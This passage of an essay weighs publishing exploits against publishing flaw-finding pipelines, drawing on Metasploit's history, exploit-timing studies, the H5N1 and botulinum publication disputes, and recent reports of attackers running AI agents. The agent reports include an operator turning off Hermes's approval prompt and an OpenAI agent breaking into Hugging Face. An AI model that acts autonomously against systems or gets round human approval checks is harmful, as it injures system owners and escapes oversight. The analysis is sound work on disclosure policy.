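No manufacturer can release a fix for a toxic molecule or a pathogen's genetic sequence. Setting *q* to zero in the formula gives 24*h* for the pipeline. I think it is wrong to conclude that the pipeline is even worse in these cases, because the formula assumes that harms add up and that every find is ready to use.

Finding 24 flaws in 24 software products can create 24 separate sets of victims, but a hostile group may need only one weapon capable of mass harm, and another 23 would add little. The group would also have to turn the pipeline's output into a working weapon. A pipeline's scorer can test a software exploit by running it, whereas a computer's prediction about a molecule or an organism may be wrong, and checking it takes a laboratory.

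Suppose one working artifact causes expected harm *H*, and a group with the pipeline has probability *p* of obtaining an equally harmful one. The pipeline's expected harm is then *pH*, which can never exceed *H*, because one artifact is enough to cause the harm and the pipeline offers only a chance of getting one. If *p* is 0.3, publishing the artifact is more than three times as harmful as publishing the pipeline.

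The reversal is not guaranteed. If the pipeline could find something four times as harmful as the published artifact, its expected harm would be 1.2*H* even at *p* = 0.3. As prediction and laboratory work become easier, *p* rises towards 1. The usual software advice is to publish artifacts once there is a fix and to be more careful with pipelines. Because this advice depends on there being a fix, it shouldn't carry over automatically to fields where there isn't one, or to software in devices that cannot receive updates.

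### Bostrom's information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Four of the types it describes help to separate what a release gives away.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a nuclear weapon. A working exploit fits this type well. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. Bostrom's examples include the idea of using fission to make a bomb, and he adds that merely showing that something is possible can encourage others to try it. A paper that describes a pipeline and reports its success rate is an idea hazard even if the team withholds all the code.

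An attention hazard comes from pointing at something that is already known. Bostrom reasons that an adversary has countless ways to do harm and faces "a vast search task" in picking a good one. Anyone who singles out the promising options shortens the search. A notice that a certain program has a serious flaw does this even without technical details.

Template hazards apply less directly. Bostrom means things people imitate, such as a competitor's way of organising its work or a bad role model. A successful pipeline's division of labour between agents and order of steps could be such a template.

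Withholding code therefore deals with only part of the problem. The Mako team kept its tools and exploits secret but published the architecture and test results, which left the idea hazard in place. Bostrom also warns that an adversary who notices someone concealing a secret may infer that it is valuable, and announcing that one has built an attack tool but will not release it tends to invite that inference.

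A running pipeline is specific code, so by format it is a data hazard, like an exploit. This classification misses the main difference between the two, because Bostrom's typology sorts information by how it passes from one person to another, not by how much more it can generate. A pipeline carries out the search that Bostrom's adversary finds daunting. If pipelines become common, pointing an attacker at one flaw will matter less, because the attacker could have found a similar one with little effort, and the hazard will shift to the pipelines that find the flaws.

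### Published artifacts feed later pipelines

So far the model has treated the two releases as separate choices, but seed libraries connect them.

The guidance that directs ChainAgent's search still applies after the flaws it was derived from are patched, because it concerns how attack steps connect and doesn't depend on those flaws being open. Wang and colleagues broke the published attack chains they had collected into 857 components and studied how one step connects to the next. They found that whether two steps fit together depended on whether the access an attacker gained at the first met the requirements of the second, not on the type of flaw. They turned this finding into general guidance for the search.

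Published fixes also serve as starting points for finding new flaws, as the curl project has seen. Carlini and colleagues describe Claude searching for flaws in GhostScript, a program that processes PDF files. After two other approaches failed, Claude read the project's public change history, found an earlier security fix, and then found another place in the code that still needed the same fix. Nobody had published an exploit for it to copy.

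In the model, this gives a published artifact a second source of harm. The patched exploit from the table has 0.1*h* of harm remaining. If, as seed material, it lets attackers with a public pipeline make half a find more on average, then with *q* = 0.8 it adds 0.5 × 0.2 × *h*, or another 0.1*h*, which doubles its total. If no attacker has a pipeline that can use the artifact, the extra harm is zero. So the hazard of publishing an exploit depends partly on which pipelines are already public, and the hazard of publishing a pipeline depends on how much seed material is available.

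Defenders can use the same seeds. A maintainer who checks for similar mistakes before publishing a fix can remove some of the other vulnerabilities a pipeline would find from it. Every fix an open-source project publishes is a seed, so these projects can seldom withhold them.

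## What happened after attack tools such as Metasploit were published?

The numbers in the model above are invented, but people have been publishing attack tools for three decades, and there are records of what happened after some of them were released. People have argued longest about Metasploit, a free tool for breaking into computers. H. D. Moore released it in October 2003 for security testers, who attack a client's systems with permission to test the defences, but anyone else could download it too.

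### What Metasploit is

Metasploit splits an attack into two parts. The exploit gets through one flaw, and the payload is the code that runs on the target afterwards, for example to give the user remote control. The framework joins the two, so a user can pick an exploit and a compatible payload, then name a target.

Most public exploits of the time were hard to take apart in this way. Moore, writing as hdm (2010) in *Metasploit and Money*, recalls that they also lacked the notes a tester needed to adapt them, so the typical one was useless for professional work. His employer had no time to build a better collection, so he built one himself, at first as a game in which the exploits were weapons and players scored by taking over machines.

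Metasploit 1.0 contained 11 exploits. Version 2.0, released in April 2004, had 19 exploits and 27 payloads. *Metasploit Hits 1000 Exploits* (2012), from Rapid7, the security company that bought the project in 2009, counts 177 exploits in March 2007 and 716 in August 2011. The total reached 1,000 in December 2012. By then Metasploit was gaining about four exploits a week, and outsiders wrote more than half of them.

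Metasploit combines a framework with a library of artifacts, so it is neither purely a pipeline nor purely a set of artifacts. Like a pipeline's harness, the framework is reusable and takes its target from whoever runs it, but it does not search for new flaws. The 19 exploits and 27 payloads in version 2.0 make at most 513 pairs, all of which rely on the same 19 flaws. Once vendors have fixed those flaws and users have installed the patches, the framework cannot break into anything until someone finds another flaw and writes an exploit for it. In the model, *N* therefore rises only as fast as people contribute exploits.

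Route Fifty's *How zero-day exploits can improve security* reports that by about 2012 Metasploit also included several hundred modules for fuzzing. The dispute over Metasploit was about its exploits, and nobody involved seems to have cared much about the fuzzing modules. Metasploit's history is therefore mainly evidence of what happens when someone publishes attacks in a form that people with little skill can use.

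### Moore and his critics

Moore told Route Fifty that Metasploit "started out as more of a political thing". In his account, attackers in 2003 had good tools and defenders did not, and he wanted both sides to be equally equipped. Companies could use Metasploit to test whether an attack would work on their own networks, and makers of security products could use it to build and test defences. He also argued that publication gave attackers little, because almost every exploit in the collection had appeared in real attacks before his team wrote a clean version.

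The early reception was poor. Some people told Moore the project was a terrible idea, and others told him the code was bad. One of the rudest critics became the second developer. After version 2.0, critics complained that he had made a toy for "script kiddies", people who run others' attacks without understanding them.

Pete Lindstrom of the research firm Spire Security made a better objection in TechTarget's *Metasploit Review*. He accepted that an organisation can lower its own risk by testing itself with Metasploit, but he thought overall risk goes up significantly because attackers can strike long before most organisations have time to patch. On this view, the organisations that test themselves benefit, while much of the added risk falls on those that don't.

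In 2011 the security strategist Joshua Corman expressed the worry as "HD Moore's Law", which the security research firm Securosis records as "Casual Attacker power grows at the rate of Metasploit". The law can also serve as advice to defenders. If anyone can download Metasploit, a company that cannot withstand it has a problem whether or not Moore should have published it.

David Litchfield, a well-known finder of software flaws, defended Metasploit on the ground that without it, criminals would still write their own tools and defenders would have none. His own experience complicates this argument. In early 2003, months before Metasploit appeared, the SQL Slammer worm hit 75,000 systems even though a patch was already available. The worm drew largely on demonstration code that Litchfield had presented at a conference, and he told TechTarget that the episode "shook my academic bubble". In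 the model's patched case, only a tenth of the harm remained, but the real fraction depends on how many people have installed the patch, and for Slammer it was plainly large.

Marcus Ranum, chief of security at Tenable Network Security, once thought that Metasploit definitely increased risk. By 2012 he thought that attack tools and defences evolved together, and that public exploits pushed owners to harden systems they would otherwise have neglected. He did not think anyone knew enough to say which effect was larger.

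### The Windows Metafile dispute

Most of this disagreement is about how much a publication adds to what attackers already had, which is its counterfactual effect. A flaw in how Windows handled one type of image file made the question urgent in December 2005.

Attackers were already using an unpatched Windows flaw when Metasploit added an exploit for it late on Tuesday 27 December 2005. Widespread reports of the attacks began only the next morning, according to Internet News' *Windows 0-Day Exploit Helped by Open Source?* (2005). By Thursday afternoon, at least 27 malicious websites were trying to infect visitors, and Microsoft still had no patch on Friday.

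Moore said attackers already knew how to abuse the flaw, since more than 50 variants of the attack were circulating. He had added the exploit to Metasploit so that people could test their own systems without installing the spyware that the real attacks carried. Patrick Hinojosa of Panda Software, an antivirus company, agreed that the exploit was circulating before Metasploit included it. He could not say whether Metasploit had helped to spread it, but he thought it unwise to publish the module before a fix existed. Ken Dunham of the security firm iDefense said that projects like Metasploit do affect how much exploitation takes place.

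None of them gave a count of attacks that had used Metasploit's version, so the dispute could not be settled. But "already in the wild" is a weaker defence than Moore made it sound, because it means only that some attackers have an exploit, and publishing a copy gives everyone else a clean, documented version. How much that matters depends on how quickly the original was already spreading, which was probably fast, since more than 50 variants were in circulation.

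The same thing happened with a flaw in Java in August 2012. Metasploit included an exploit for it before Oracle, which makes Java, had a patch. When the patch came out, Metasploit's developers ran their exploit against it to confirm that the patch worked.

### Four years of honeypots

In *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks*, Ramirez-Silva and Dacier (2007) of the Eurecom Institute in France tried to count these attacks using almost four years of records from honeypots. Honeypots are decoy computers with no real users, so nearly all contact with them is suspect. The honeypot network had grown to about 50 sites in 30 countries.

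The researchers first ran the exploits in Metasploit 2.7 against a laboratory copy of their decoy and recorded the traffic, which produced about 4,000 recordings covering 132 exploits. They compared these with some 150,000 clusters in their records. Each cluster was a group of attacking machines that had behaved so similarly that they were probably running the same tool. About 19,000 clusters matched, but many of the matches were clearly accidental, since some exploits each resembled thousands of clusters. The researchers therefore kept only the 700 clusters whose activity rose around the date when Metasploit first included the matching exploit.

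In those 700 clusters, attacks peaked one day after the release and had mostly died away a day or two later. Some started a little before the official release. The attacks came from more than 70 countries.

Ramirez-Silva and Dacier had expected the attacks to come from script kiddies. If thousands of amateurs were hearing about a new exploit from one another, attacks should rise for some days and then decline over weeks. A burst lasting a day or two suggested to them that a small number of organised groups watched for each release and immediately tried it against as much of the internet as they could reach. This is hard to reconcile with Moore's later remark to Route Fifty that "The bad guys don't use Metasploit."

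Part of this result comes from the method, however. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier kept a cluster only if its busiest day fell within five days of the release, so the combined graph was bound to have a hump near that date. But an 11-day window covers less than 1% of four years. By a rough calculation, if the busiest days of all 19,000 clusters had fallen at random, about 140 would have landed in the window, and they found 700. The filter also does not explain why the hump is so narrow. There probably was a real burst, though its exact shape is less certain than the graph suggests.

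They then repeated the search around later versions of Metasploit, which re-released the older exploits. This could have given better evidence that Metasploit caused attacks, because re-releases don't coincide with news about the flaw. A new exploit often appears while the flaw is being widely discussed, so attacks that week may have nothing to do with Metasploit. The search found about 1,300 further clusters, but with up to seven release dates to match, chance alone could have produced about 970. The two largest bursts each came from a single exploit, and both occurred before the release date.

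The decoys were also simple machines that mostly catch attackers who scan the whole internet. Somebody who used Metasploit six months later against one chosen company would not appear in these records. So the finding that attacks fade within two days applies to mass scanning, and is weak evidence of how long a published exploit stays useful.

### Does public exploit code cause attacks?

Most flaws never get a public exploit. In *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020) checked 75,807 catalogued flaws over six years against two public collections of exploits and found one for 3,164 of them. The study counted published exploits, not attacks. The median time for an exploit to appear was two days, but a minority of late ones raised the mean to 91 days.

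The largest body of figures on attacks comes from a series of reports by Kenna Security, whose software helps companies decide what to patch first, and the Cyentia Institute, a research firm that analysed Kenna's data. *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 1* covered 94,597 flaws and found attacks seven times more likely where exploit code existed. *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021) covered almost 60,000 flaws from 2017 to 2020. Exploit code existed for 6.5% of them, 3.7% had been used in real attacks, and 1.3% fell into both groups.

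Attackers had used one in five of the flaws with public exploit code, compared with about one in 39 of the rest. Yet roughly two thirds of the flaws they used had no known public exploit. Attacks on those flaws tend to be small. Among flaws that attackers used, those with public code had nearly 15 times the activity and affected six times as many organisations. If the 15-fold difference is an average per flaw, flaws with public code accounted for about nine tenths of all recorded attack activity.

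The report focused on timing and found that attacks ran on average 98 days earlier when exploit code came out before the patch than when it came out afterwards. An earlier analysis of 473 exploited flaws, announced in Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?* (2020), put the gap at 47 days. The gap grows with the length of the observation period, which explains much of the difference between the two figures.

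Cyentia and Kenna tested three explanations for the shift:

- Early exploit code might frighten organisations into patching sooner, which would help defenders. The data from nearly 500 organisations pointed slightly the other way. They took 63 days on average to fix a flaw when the exploit came first and 53 days when the patch did.
- Early code might help security companies to detect attacks that were happening anyway, so that attacks would only seem to start earlier. But detection rules arrived more slowly when the exploit came before the patch, and less than 0.2% of all recorded attack activity fell on the day a rule came into use.
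- Early code might simply help attackers. Cyentia and Kenna could not reject this, and concluded that releasing exploits before patches helps attackers more than defenders.

The paper says it ruled out all the other hypotheses, but it ruled out only two. It did not rule out the most worrying alternative, which is that exploit writers and attackers may both be drawn to the same flaws, those that are easy to use and sit in popular software. In that case, exploit code and attacks would appear together even if neither caused the other. Attacks can also prompt the release of exploit code. In the Windows Metafile case, the attacks came first, then Metasploit's copy of them, then the patch. A dataset would record that as an early exploit followed by many early attacks.

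Volume 1 reports that detected attacks increase about fivefold once exploit code is released. Because the figure compares the same flaws before and after release, the increase can't be explained by some flaws being more attractive than others. It could still reflect publicity or better detection that arrived at the same time as the code.

In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) used 2.4 billion alerts from detection systems at 960 firms to compare flaws whose finders told everyone at once with flaws whose finders first told the maker or a security company. When finders told everyone at once, attacks started sooner, reached more of the firms and stopped sooner, but the total number of attacks was about the same. In a post for LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra suggest that attackers gave up earlier because defenders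 had put countermeasures in place earlier. They do not take their results as proof that limited disclosure is better.

Mitra and Ransbotham were measuring something different from Cyentia and Kenna, who found far more attacks where code was public and no faster patching, so the two results need not conflict. Mitra and Ransbotham studied who learns about a flaw first, and news of a flaw is as useful to someone who needs to block it as to someone who wants to exploit it. Cyentia and Kenna studied working code, which saves an attacker the labour of writing an exploit. It would not be surprising if publishing an exploit did more harm than publishing a notice.

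Mitra and Ransbotham also found that full disclosure had a larger effect when many flaws were coming out at once, perhaps because attackers take advantage of overstretched defenders. If the pattern still holds, the surge in disclosed flaws in 2026 means publishing an exploit early does more harm now than when they collected their data.

There is reasonably good evidence that public exploits make attacks happen sooner, but weaker evidence on how many attacks they add. The evidence on timing may be enough for someone deciding when to publish. Cyentia and Kenna recommend waiting for the patch and then leaving a gap before publishing the exploit, because organisations take so long to install patches. They praise Project Zero, Google's team for finding zero-days, for adding 30 days to allow for installation.

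### Tools that search

Metasploit mostly packages flaws that somebody has already found. Scanners and fuzzers are closer to a discovery pipeline because they go looking.

SATAN, which Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released in April 1995, scanned the computers on a network and listed known weaknesses in their configuration. Its release caused alarm in the press and predictions of a wave of break-ins. No such wave is on record, but nobody was measuring break-ins well enough in 1995 to rule out a smaller rise. Scanners have since become routine equipment. The analyst Mike Rothman told TechTarget that SATAN was one of a line of tools that helped both attackers and defenders work better and faster. However, SATAN could only find new targets for flaws it was already programmed to detect. Its *N* was large because so many networks were badly configured, and an administrator could reduce it by running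 the tool and correcting the settings.

Fuzzers do find new flaws. The browser fuzzer cross_fuzz showed how much software makers gain from having such a tool before everyone else does. OSS-Fuzz, a free service that Google launched in 2016, made that head start routine. It continuously runs fuzzers on important open-source projects that have agreed to take part. The software is public, so anyone can run the same fuzzers on the same code, but OSS-Fuzz first reports each flaw privately to the project's maintainers. It opens the report to everyone after a fix or after 90 days. By 2025, Google counted more than 13,000 vulnerabilities that the service had helped find and fix across about 1,000 projects.

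OSS-Fuzz, like MobileCybench, publishes the pipeline and holds back the artifacts. This works for OSS-Fuzz largely because Google ran the search first, with an enormous amount of computing power. Anyone who downloads the fuzzer today repeats a search that Google has been running for years, and maintainers already know about most of the flaws it can find. In the model, this head start pushes *q*, the share of flaws that defenders fix first, towards 1. A university team that runs an AI pipeline once on 50 programs and then publishes it has not given the defenders of other software that head start.

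OSS-Fuzz has found 13,000 vulnerabilities, and public fuzzers have caused no well-known disaster, which is somewhat reassuring. But such harm would be hard to see, because an attacker who finds a zero-day with a public fuzzer has every reason to hide how they found it. Fuzzers also typically produce only a crash, which takes skill to turn into a working exploit, whereas AI pipelines increasingly do that part too.

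### AI agents in attackers' hands

Reports of attackers using published AI agents began to appear in 2025. That September, Check Point Research, part of an Israeli security company, described HexStrike AI, an open-source system by the researcher Muhammad Osama that lets AI agents run security tests. Security Affairs' *Crooks turn HexStrike AI into a weapon for fresh vulnerabilities* quotes Check Point as saying that within hours of HexStrike AI's release, people on criminal forums were trying to use it on newly disclosed flaws in Citrix networking products. They claimed it cut the time needed for an attack from days to under ten minutes.

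Forum posts are better evidence of criminals' interest than of their success, since criminals boast. Defenders were also moving quickly. Daily Security Review's *Hackers Turn to HexStrike-AI to Accelerate Exploitation of N-Day Flaws* cites monitoring data showing that the number of systems exposed to the most serious flaw fell from 28,000 to nearly 8,000 in about a week. That still left thousands of systems open to anyone who could attack in minutes.

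Harder evidence came in July 2026, when Hunt.io, a company that tracks attackers' servers, and the researcher Bob Diachenko found a server whose owner had left its files open to the public. They report in *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026) that somebody was using the server to spy on Thailand's finance ministry. Hermes, an open-source agent that the company Nous Research had released in February, did much of the work. The operator had switched off the setting that makes Hermes ask a person before running risky commands. The agent explored the ministry's network, searched its files and looked for ways to gain more control. The intruders had got into several systems, but Hunt.io and Diachenko found no sign that data had left the network and could not tell how the intruders first got in. The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy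 on Thailand's finance ministry* adds that the ministry had not acknowledged the incident.

Nous Research's Hermes is one of the most widely used general-purpose agents. It is not an attack tool, so a rule against publishing attack pipelines would not have kept it from these intruders. The artifacts on the server were older and included exploits for flaws from 2021 and a Metasploit module for a 2017 flaw in software that came with Windows Server 2003.

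Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described another Hermes user the same month. This operator ran the agent on DeepSeek, a language model from China, and let it choose targets and find published exploit code by itself. All of the agent's attacks failed because the systems it tried were not set up as the exploits required. In a separate campaign, the operator manually took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. When told to share some files, the agent exposed the operator's whole working directory to the internet, and Unit 42 read the logs.

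Unit 42 thinks the agent narrowly failed and would have compromised less carefully configured targets. That seems plausible. Still, in the one case where the logs allow a comparison, a person with published exploits did better than an agent with them.

Later in the year, reports went beyond single cases. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on computer security, said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that organisations in several sectors had suffered incidents involving agent frameworks originally built for security testing. The NCSC named Artex as the main one. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks caused downtime and others left intruders with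 a foothold in a network.

According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses that attackers exploited were new, and the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. But attacks became faster, cheaper, more persistent and larger in scale, which the agency attributed largely to freely available frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. This is much closer to what critics feared from Metasploit than to a surge in zero-day attacks. The public agents have made old attacks more dangerous by trying them on more targets, including those whose owners never installed the patch.

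Evidence of harm from published pipelines that discover new flaws is still thin. Earlier in November, Martin (2026) noted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the surge in flaws found. An AI agent used two unknown flaws when it broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, but that agent belonged to OpenAI and was not a published tool used by a criminal. The absence of other cases is only mildly comforting, because a careful attacker with a private list of zero-days would leave much less to find. Both Hermes operations were discovered because a server was left open, so the known cases lean towards careless attackers with old exploits.

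## Which did biologists withhold, methods or results?

Software researchers have mostly argued about releases that went ahead. Biologists have also argued about papers that somebody tried to hold back, which forced people to say which part of a paper was dangerous. A biology paper usually contains a conclusion, the methods that led to it, and detailed results such as a genetic sequence. The methods are roughly equivalent to an attack-discovery pipeline, since another laboratory can apply them to something else, and a sequence is roughly equivalent to an attack that a pipeline finds.

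### Two bird flu papers

H5N1 is a type of bird flu that rarely infects people. By early 2012 about 60% of the people known to have caught it had died, though some experts think that figure exaggerates the danger. The virus did not spread easily from person to person, and virologists disagreed about whether it ever could.

Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, first published in Nature in May 2012, traces the research to 2006, when a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made it a priority. NIH later funded two teams, one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo. By 2011 each team had made a virus that could pass through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Fouchier sent his paper to Science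 and Kawaoka sent his to Nature.

The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee of scientists, lawyers and security experts, whether the journals should publish. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out that the board had no legal power to stop them. The board had never advised restricting a paper, and in 2005 it had supported full publication of two papers on reconstructing the 1918 pandemic flu virus. Its acting chair, Paul Keim, later said he partly regretted that decision.

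### What the board wanted left out

After more than five weeks of review, the board unanimously advised in November 2011 against publishing the two manuscripts in full. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) made the advice public on 20 December. The board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit "the methodological and other details that could enable replication of the experiments". Vetted scientists and health officials would get the full details privately.

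The members gave their reasons in Science the following month, in an article reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They thought the world needed to know that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, so that governments could prepare. But they feared that a person, organisation or government could use the details to develop a similar virus, and judged that this possible harm outweighed the benefits of full publication. They wanted strict limits on both the experimental details and the results.

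The NSABB wanted to withhold both methods and results. In its *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), the board said it had meant to remove data that would let someone repeat the experiments or produce the same viruses "through other means". Someone would need the methods to repeat the experiments, but only the detailed results to make the viruses another way, so withholding just one would still have let someone make them.

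The methods, however, were much less secret than the results. In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together 22 participants, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, to discuss the papers. According to the meeting's report, neither team had used new methods, so knowledgeable scientists could work out what an editor had removed. The specific mutations were new. *Osterholm's Letter to the National Institute of Health* (2012) quotes an unnamed flu virologist who thought that only a handful of laboratories could run a search like Fouchier's, but that many could use the published result.

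In the earlier model of hazards that no one can patch, *p* was the chance that a group with the pipeline would obtain something as harmful as the published artifact. If the unnamed virologist was right, *p* was small for nearly everyone in 2012, so the paper's results were more dangerous than its methods.

### Why the board reversed itself

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised manuscripts. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

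| Part of the papers | Advice in late 2011 | Advice in March 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| General conclusion | Publish | Publish |
| Methods | Withhold, but share with vetted users | Publish |
| Mutations and other detailed data | Withhold, but share with vetted users | Publish |
| Any further information that would yield a virus both highly lethal and airborne in mammals | Not treated separately | Leave out |

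The majority gave several reasons. They no longer thought the data were "immediately enabling", meaning that someone could soon use them to cause harm. Fouchier had clarified that his virus did not kill the ferrets that caught it through the air, which the first version had not made clear to some members. The board had also seen unpublished findings about how the virus was evolving in nature, which suggested that health agencies could use the mutation data to spot dangerous strains. The majority also worried about international cooperation. Countries where H5N1 circulates share virus samples under an agreement that took years to negotiate, and they might see redaction by the United States as hoarding.

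These were changes in the evidence, or at least in how the majority read it. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, told Nature that he had seen no new data that made the virus look less dangerous.

The original advice also depended on finding a way to get the withheld details to people who needed them, and the journals had agreed to consider redaction only on that condition. By March nobody had found one. NIH's director, Francis Collins, told the board that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up such a system quickly. According to Scientific American, the members understood that they could now vote only for full publication or for none. In *One Study, Two Paths*, board member Ken Berns said that officials "couldn't make redaction work" because there was no good international mechanism and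 no agency would take on the job.

The reversal is therefore weaker evidence for open publication than the vote suggests. Most members decided that publishing everything was better than publishing nothing, not that it was better than their own first proposal. Keim and several others said afterwards that they would still have preferred to publish with controlled access to some of the data. When the board recommended publication, it also urged the government to build a system for sharing sensitive findings with vetted researchers, because it expected to need one soon.

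Collins accepted the NSABB's advice in April 2012 (*Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*). Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May and Science published Fouchier's in June.

### Osterholm's dissent

Michael Osterholm, who directed an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, voted to publish Kawaoka's paper and against publishing Fouchier's. Two weeks after the meeting, somebody leaked a letter of complaint he had sent to NIH. His centre's news service summarised the letter in *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (CIDRAP, 2012).

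Osterholm argued that NIH officials had arranged the agenda and speakers to produce the outcome they got, though he said he did not suspect a sinister motive. The experts who told the board how hard it would be to repeat the work were doing similar work, so the decision would affect them. Nobody working directly on H5N1 surveillance spoke. When Osterholm asked officials at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Organisation for Animal Health, they generally told him that the mutation data would change little in most affected countries without major new money. He called the classified security briefing one of the most useless he had attended. It had not covered the risk that careless researchers would repeat the experiments in unsuitable laboratories.

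Much of Osterholm's worry was about accidents. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* notes that he pointed to the H1N1 flu virus, which returned in 1977 after twenty years' absence. He was convinced that it had leaked from a Russian laboratory working on a vaccine. On this view, publishing the methods and results is dangerous even if every reader means well.

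Osterholm also disclosed that Fouchier had told the meeting about a further, unpublished finding that raised the same concerns. He expected the dispute to repeat with the next manuscript. Although he objected to publishing certain details, he told Maher, in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, that he still supported this kind of research.

CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* reports that Amy Patterson, NIH's associate director for science policy, said Osterholm had misunderstood the purpose of the meeting. She said NIH had asked the board to judge the revised manuscripts, not to reconsider its earlier verdict, and had not designed the agenda to produce any particular result.

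The other five dissenters may not have shared Osterholm's complaints about process, but all six thought Fouchier's revised paper was "immediately and directly enabling". They also thought surveillance systems were poorly equipped to catch a highly transmissible flu virus before it spread, and that too much attention to laboratory mutations could distract from those arising in nature.

Much of this disagreement is about how much skill the experiments require, and the board had poor evidence on that. *Restricted Science* takes nearly the opposite view to Osterholm, arguing that fears of copying were exaggerated because scientists learn to do such experiments over years of practice, and published articles convey little of that skill. It also criticises the board for interviewing the lead authors but never the scientists and technicians who had done the laboratory work and could have said how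 hard it was.

### What the bird flu papers were good for

Supporters of publication expected better surveillance and faster vaccines. Twelve years later, Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* asked virologists what had come of it. (Gain-of-function research here means experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous.)

Troy Sutton, a virologist at Pennsylvania State University, said the two teams found different mutations that had comparable effects on how the virus spread and all affected the same part of it. Researchers now check that part when a new H5N1 strain appears, and they prioritize strains with worrying changes for risk assessment and vaccine development. An NIH spokesperson likewise said that earlier work of this kind had shown which mutations are a greater threat to people.

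Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, doubts that this matters much. He argues that viruses in the wild face different pressures from those in a lab and may evolve differently. He also says the H5N1 research gave developers nothing new they could have used to make countermeasures for people. Even Ralph Baric, a virologist who defends the research, described its downside as a published template for making flu spread better between ferrets.

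The record of flu surveillance supports some of Lipsitch's doubts. According to *Viral factors in influenza pandemic risk assessment* (2016), nobody had ever detected a closely related precursor in an animal or a person before a new pandemic flu strain emerged. A list of warning signs helps only if somebody samples the right animal in time. But sampling has grown a great deal since H5N1 reached American dairy cattle in 2024, so a list may be more useful now than it was in 2012. *Pandemic risk stemming from the bovine H5N1 outbreak* argues that scientists should not study only the viruses already in circulation, because pandemics come from what those viruses turn into. It also argues that the limits on studying altered viruses have left scientists less able to judge the present outbreak.

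There is fair evidence that the papers changed how scientists rank flu strains, but none that they led to a vaccine or stopped an outbreak. Sutton also thinks the specific mutations matter less than their effects on the virus. If he is right, a redacted paper that described those effects might have preserved part of the benefit, although a laboratory comparing sequences would still want the exact mutations. No misuse of either paper is known. That is only mildly reassuring, because the board was worried about a catastrophic event that would be very unlikely in any one year.

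### A toxin without its sequence

In 2013 a team led by Stephen Arnon at the California Department of Public Health reported finding what it believed to be a new type of botulinum toxin in a sample from a sick baby, but withheld the toxin's genetic sequence. Botulinum toxin is the most poisonous substance known. The known types all had antitoxins, but the team reported that the available antitoxins did not work against this one. The Journal of Infectious Diseases would normally have required the sequence, but at Arnon's request it published two papers on the toxin without it.

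The line between what to publish and what to withhold was clearer here than in the board's proposal for bird flu. The toxin had turned up in a patient, so there was no search method to keep secret. The only dangerous detail was the sequence, which the journal planned to publish once somebody had developed an antitoxin, according to Branswell, an infectious diseases reporter. In effect, the journal was following coordinated disclosure, with the antitoxin as the patch.

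Withholding caused problems because Arnon also kept the sequence and the bacterium from the people who could have developed defences. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom from Deadly Toxin* (2014) used emails obtained under California's public records law to show that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, first asked for the bacterium in 2011 and received it in January 2014. NIH and army scientists also wanted it, to test the government's stockpile of antitoxins. When Andreas Rummel, a botulinum researcher in Germany, asked for the sequence, Arnon suggested that he search online for botulinum and Iran. Rummel said that even part of the sequence would have helped laboratories around the world to recognise the toxin in patients.

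The health department first told journalists that federal agencies had asked for the secrecy, but later admitted that this was untrue. The journal's editors said they had expected Arnon to share his material with reputable scientists. One of the journal's reviewers, who had predicted the problem, agreed that the sequence was too dangerous to release at once but thought the paper would be of little value without it. The reviewer advised waiting a year or two until countermeasures existed and then publishing everything. Fouchier similarly asked Branswell why the team had to rush.

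More than a year after publication, outside researchers at the CDC and the University of Wisconsin found that an antitoxin that had existed all along could block the toxin. CIDRAP's *Novel botulinum toxin less dangerous than thought* describes their work, which showed that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types. Susan Maslanka, who led the study, guessed that the Californian team had tested it against an older and weaker antitoxin. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration, who knew of her group's early results, had already published the sequence in December 2014. The first alarm did have some basis, since *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins* reports that antitoxins neutralise this toxin much less efficiently than the familiar types.

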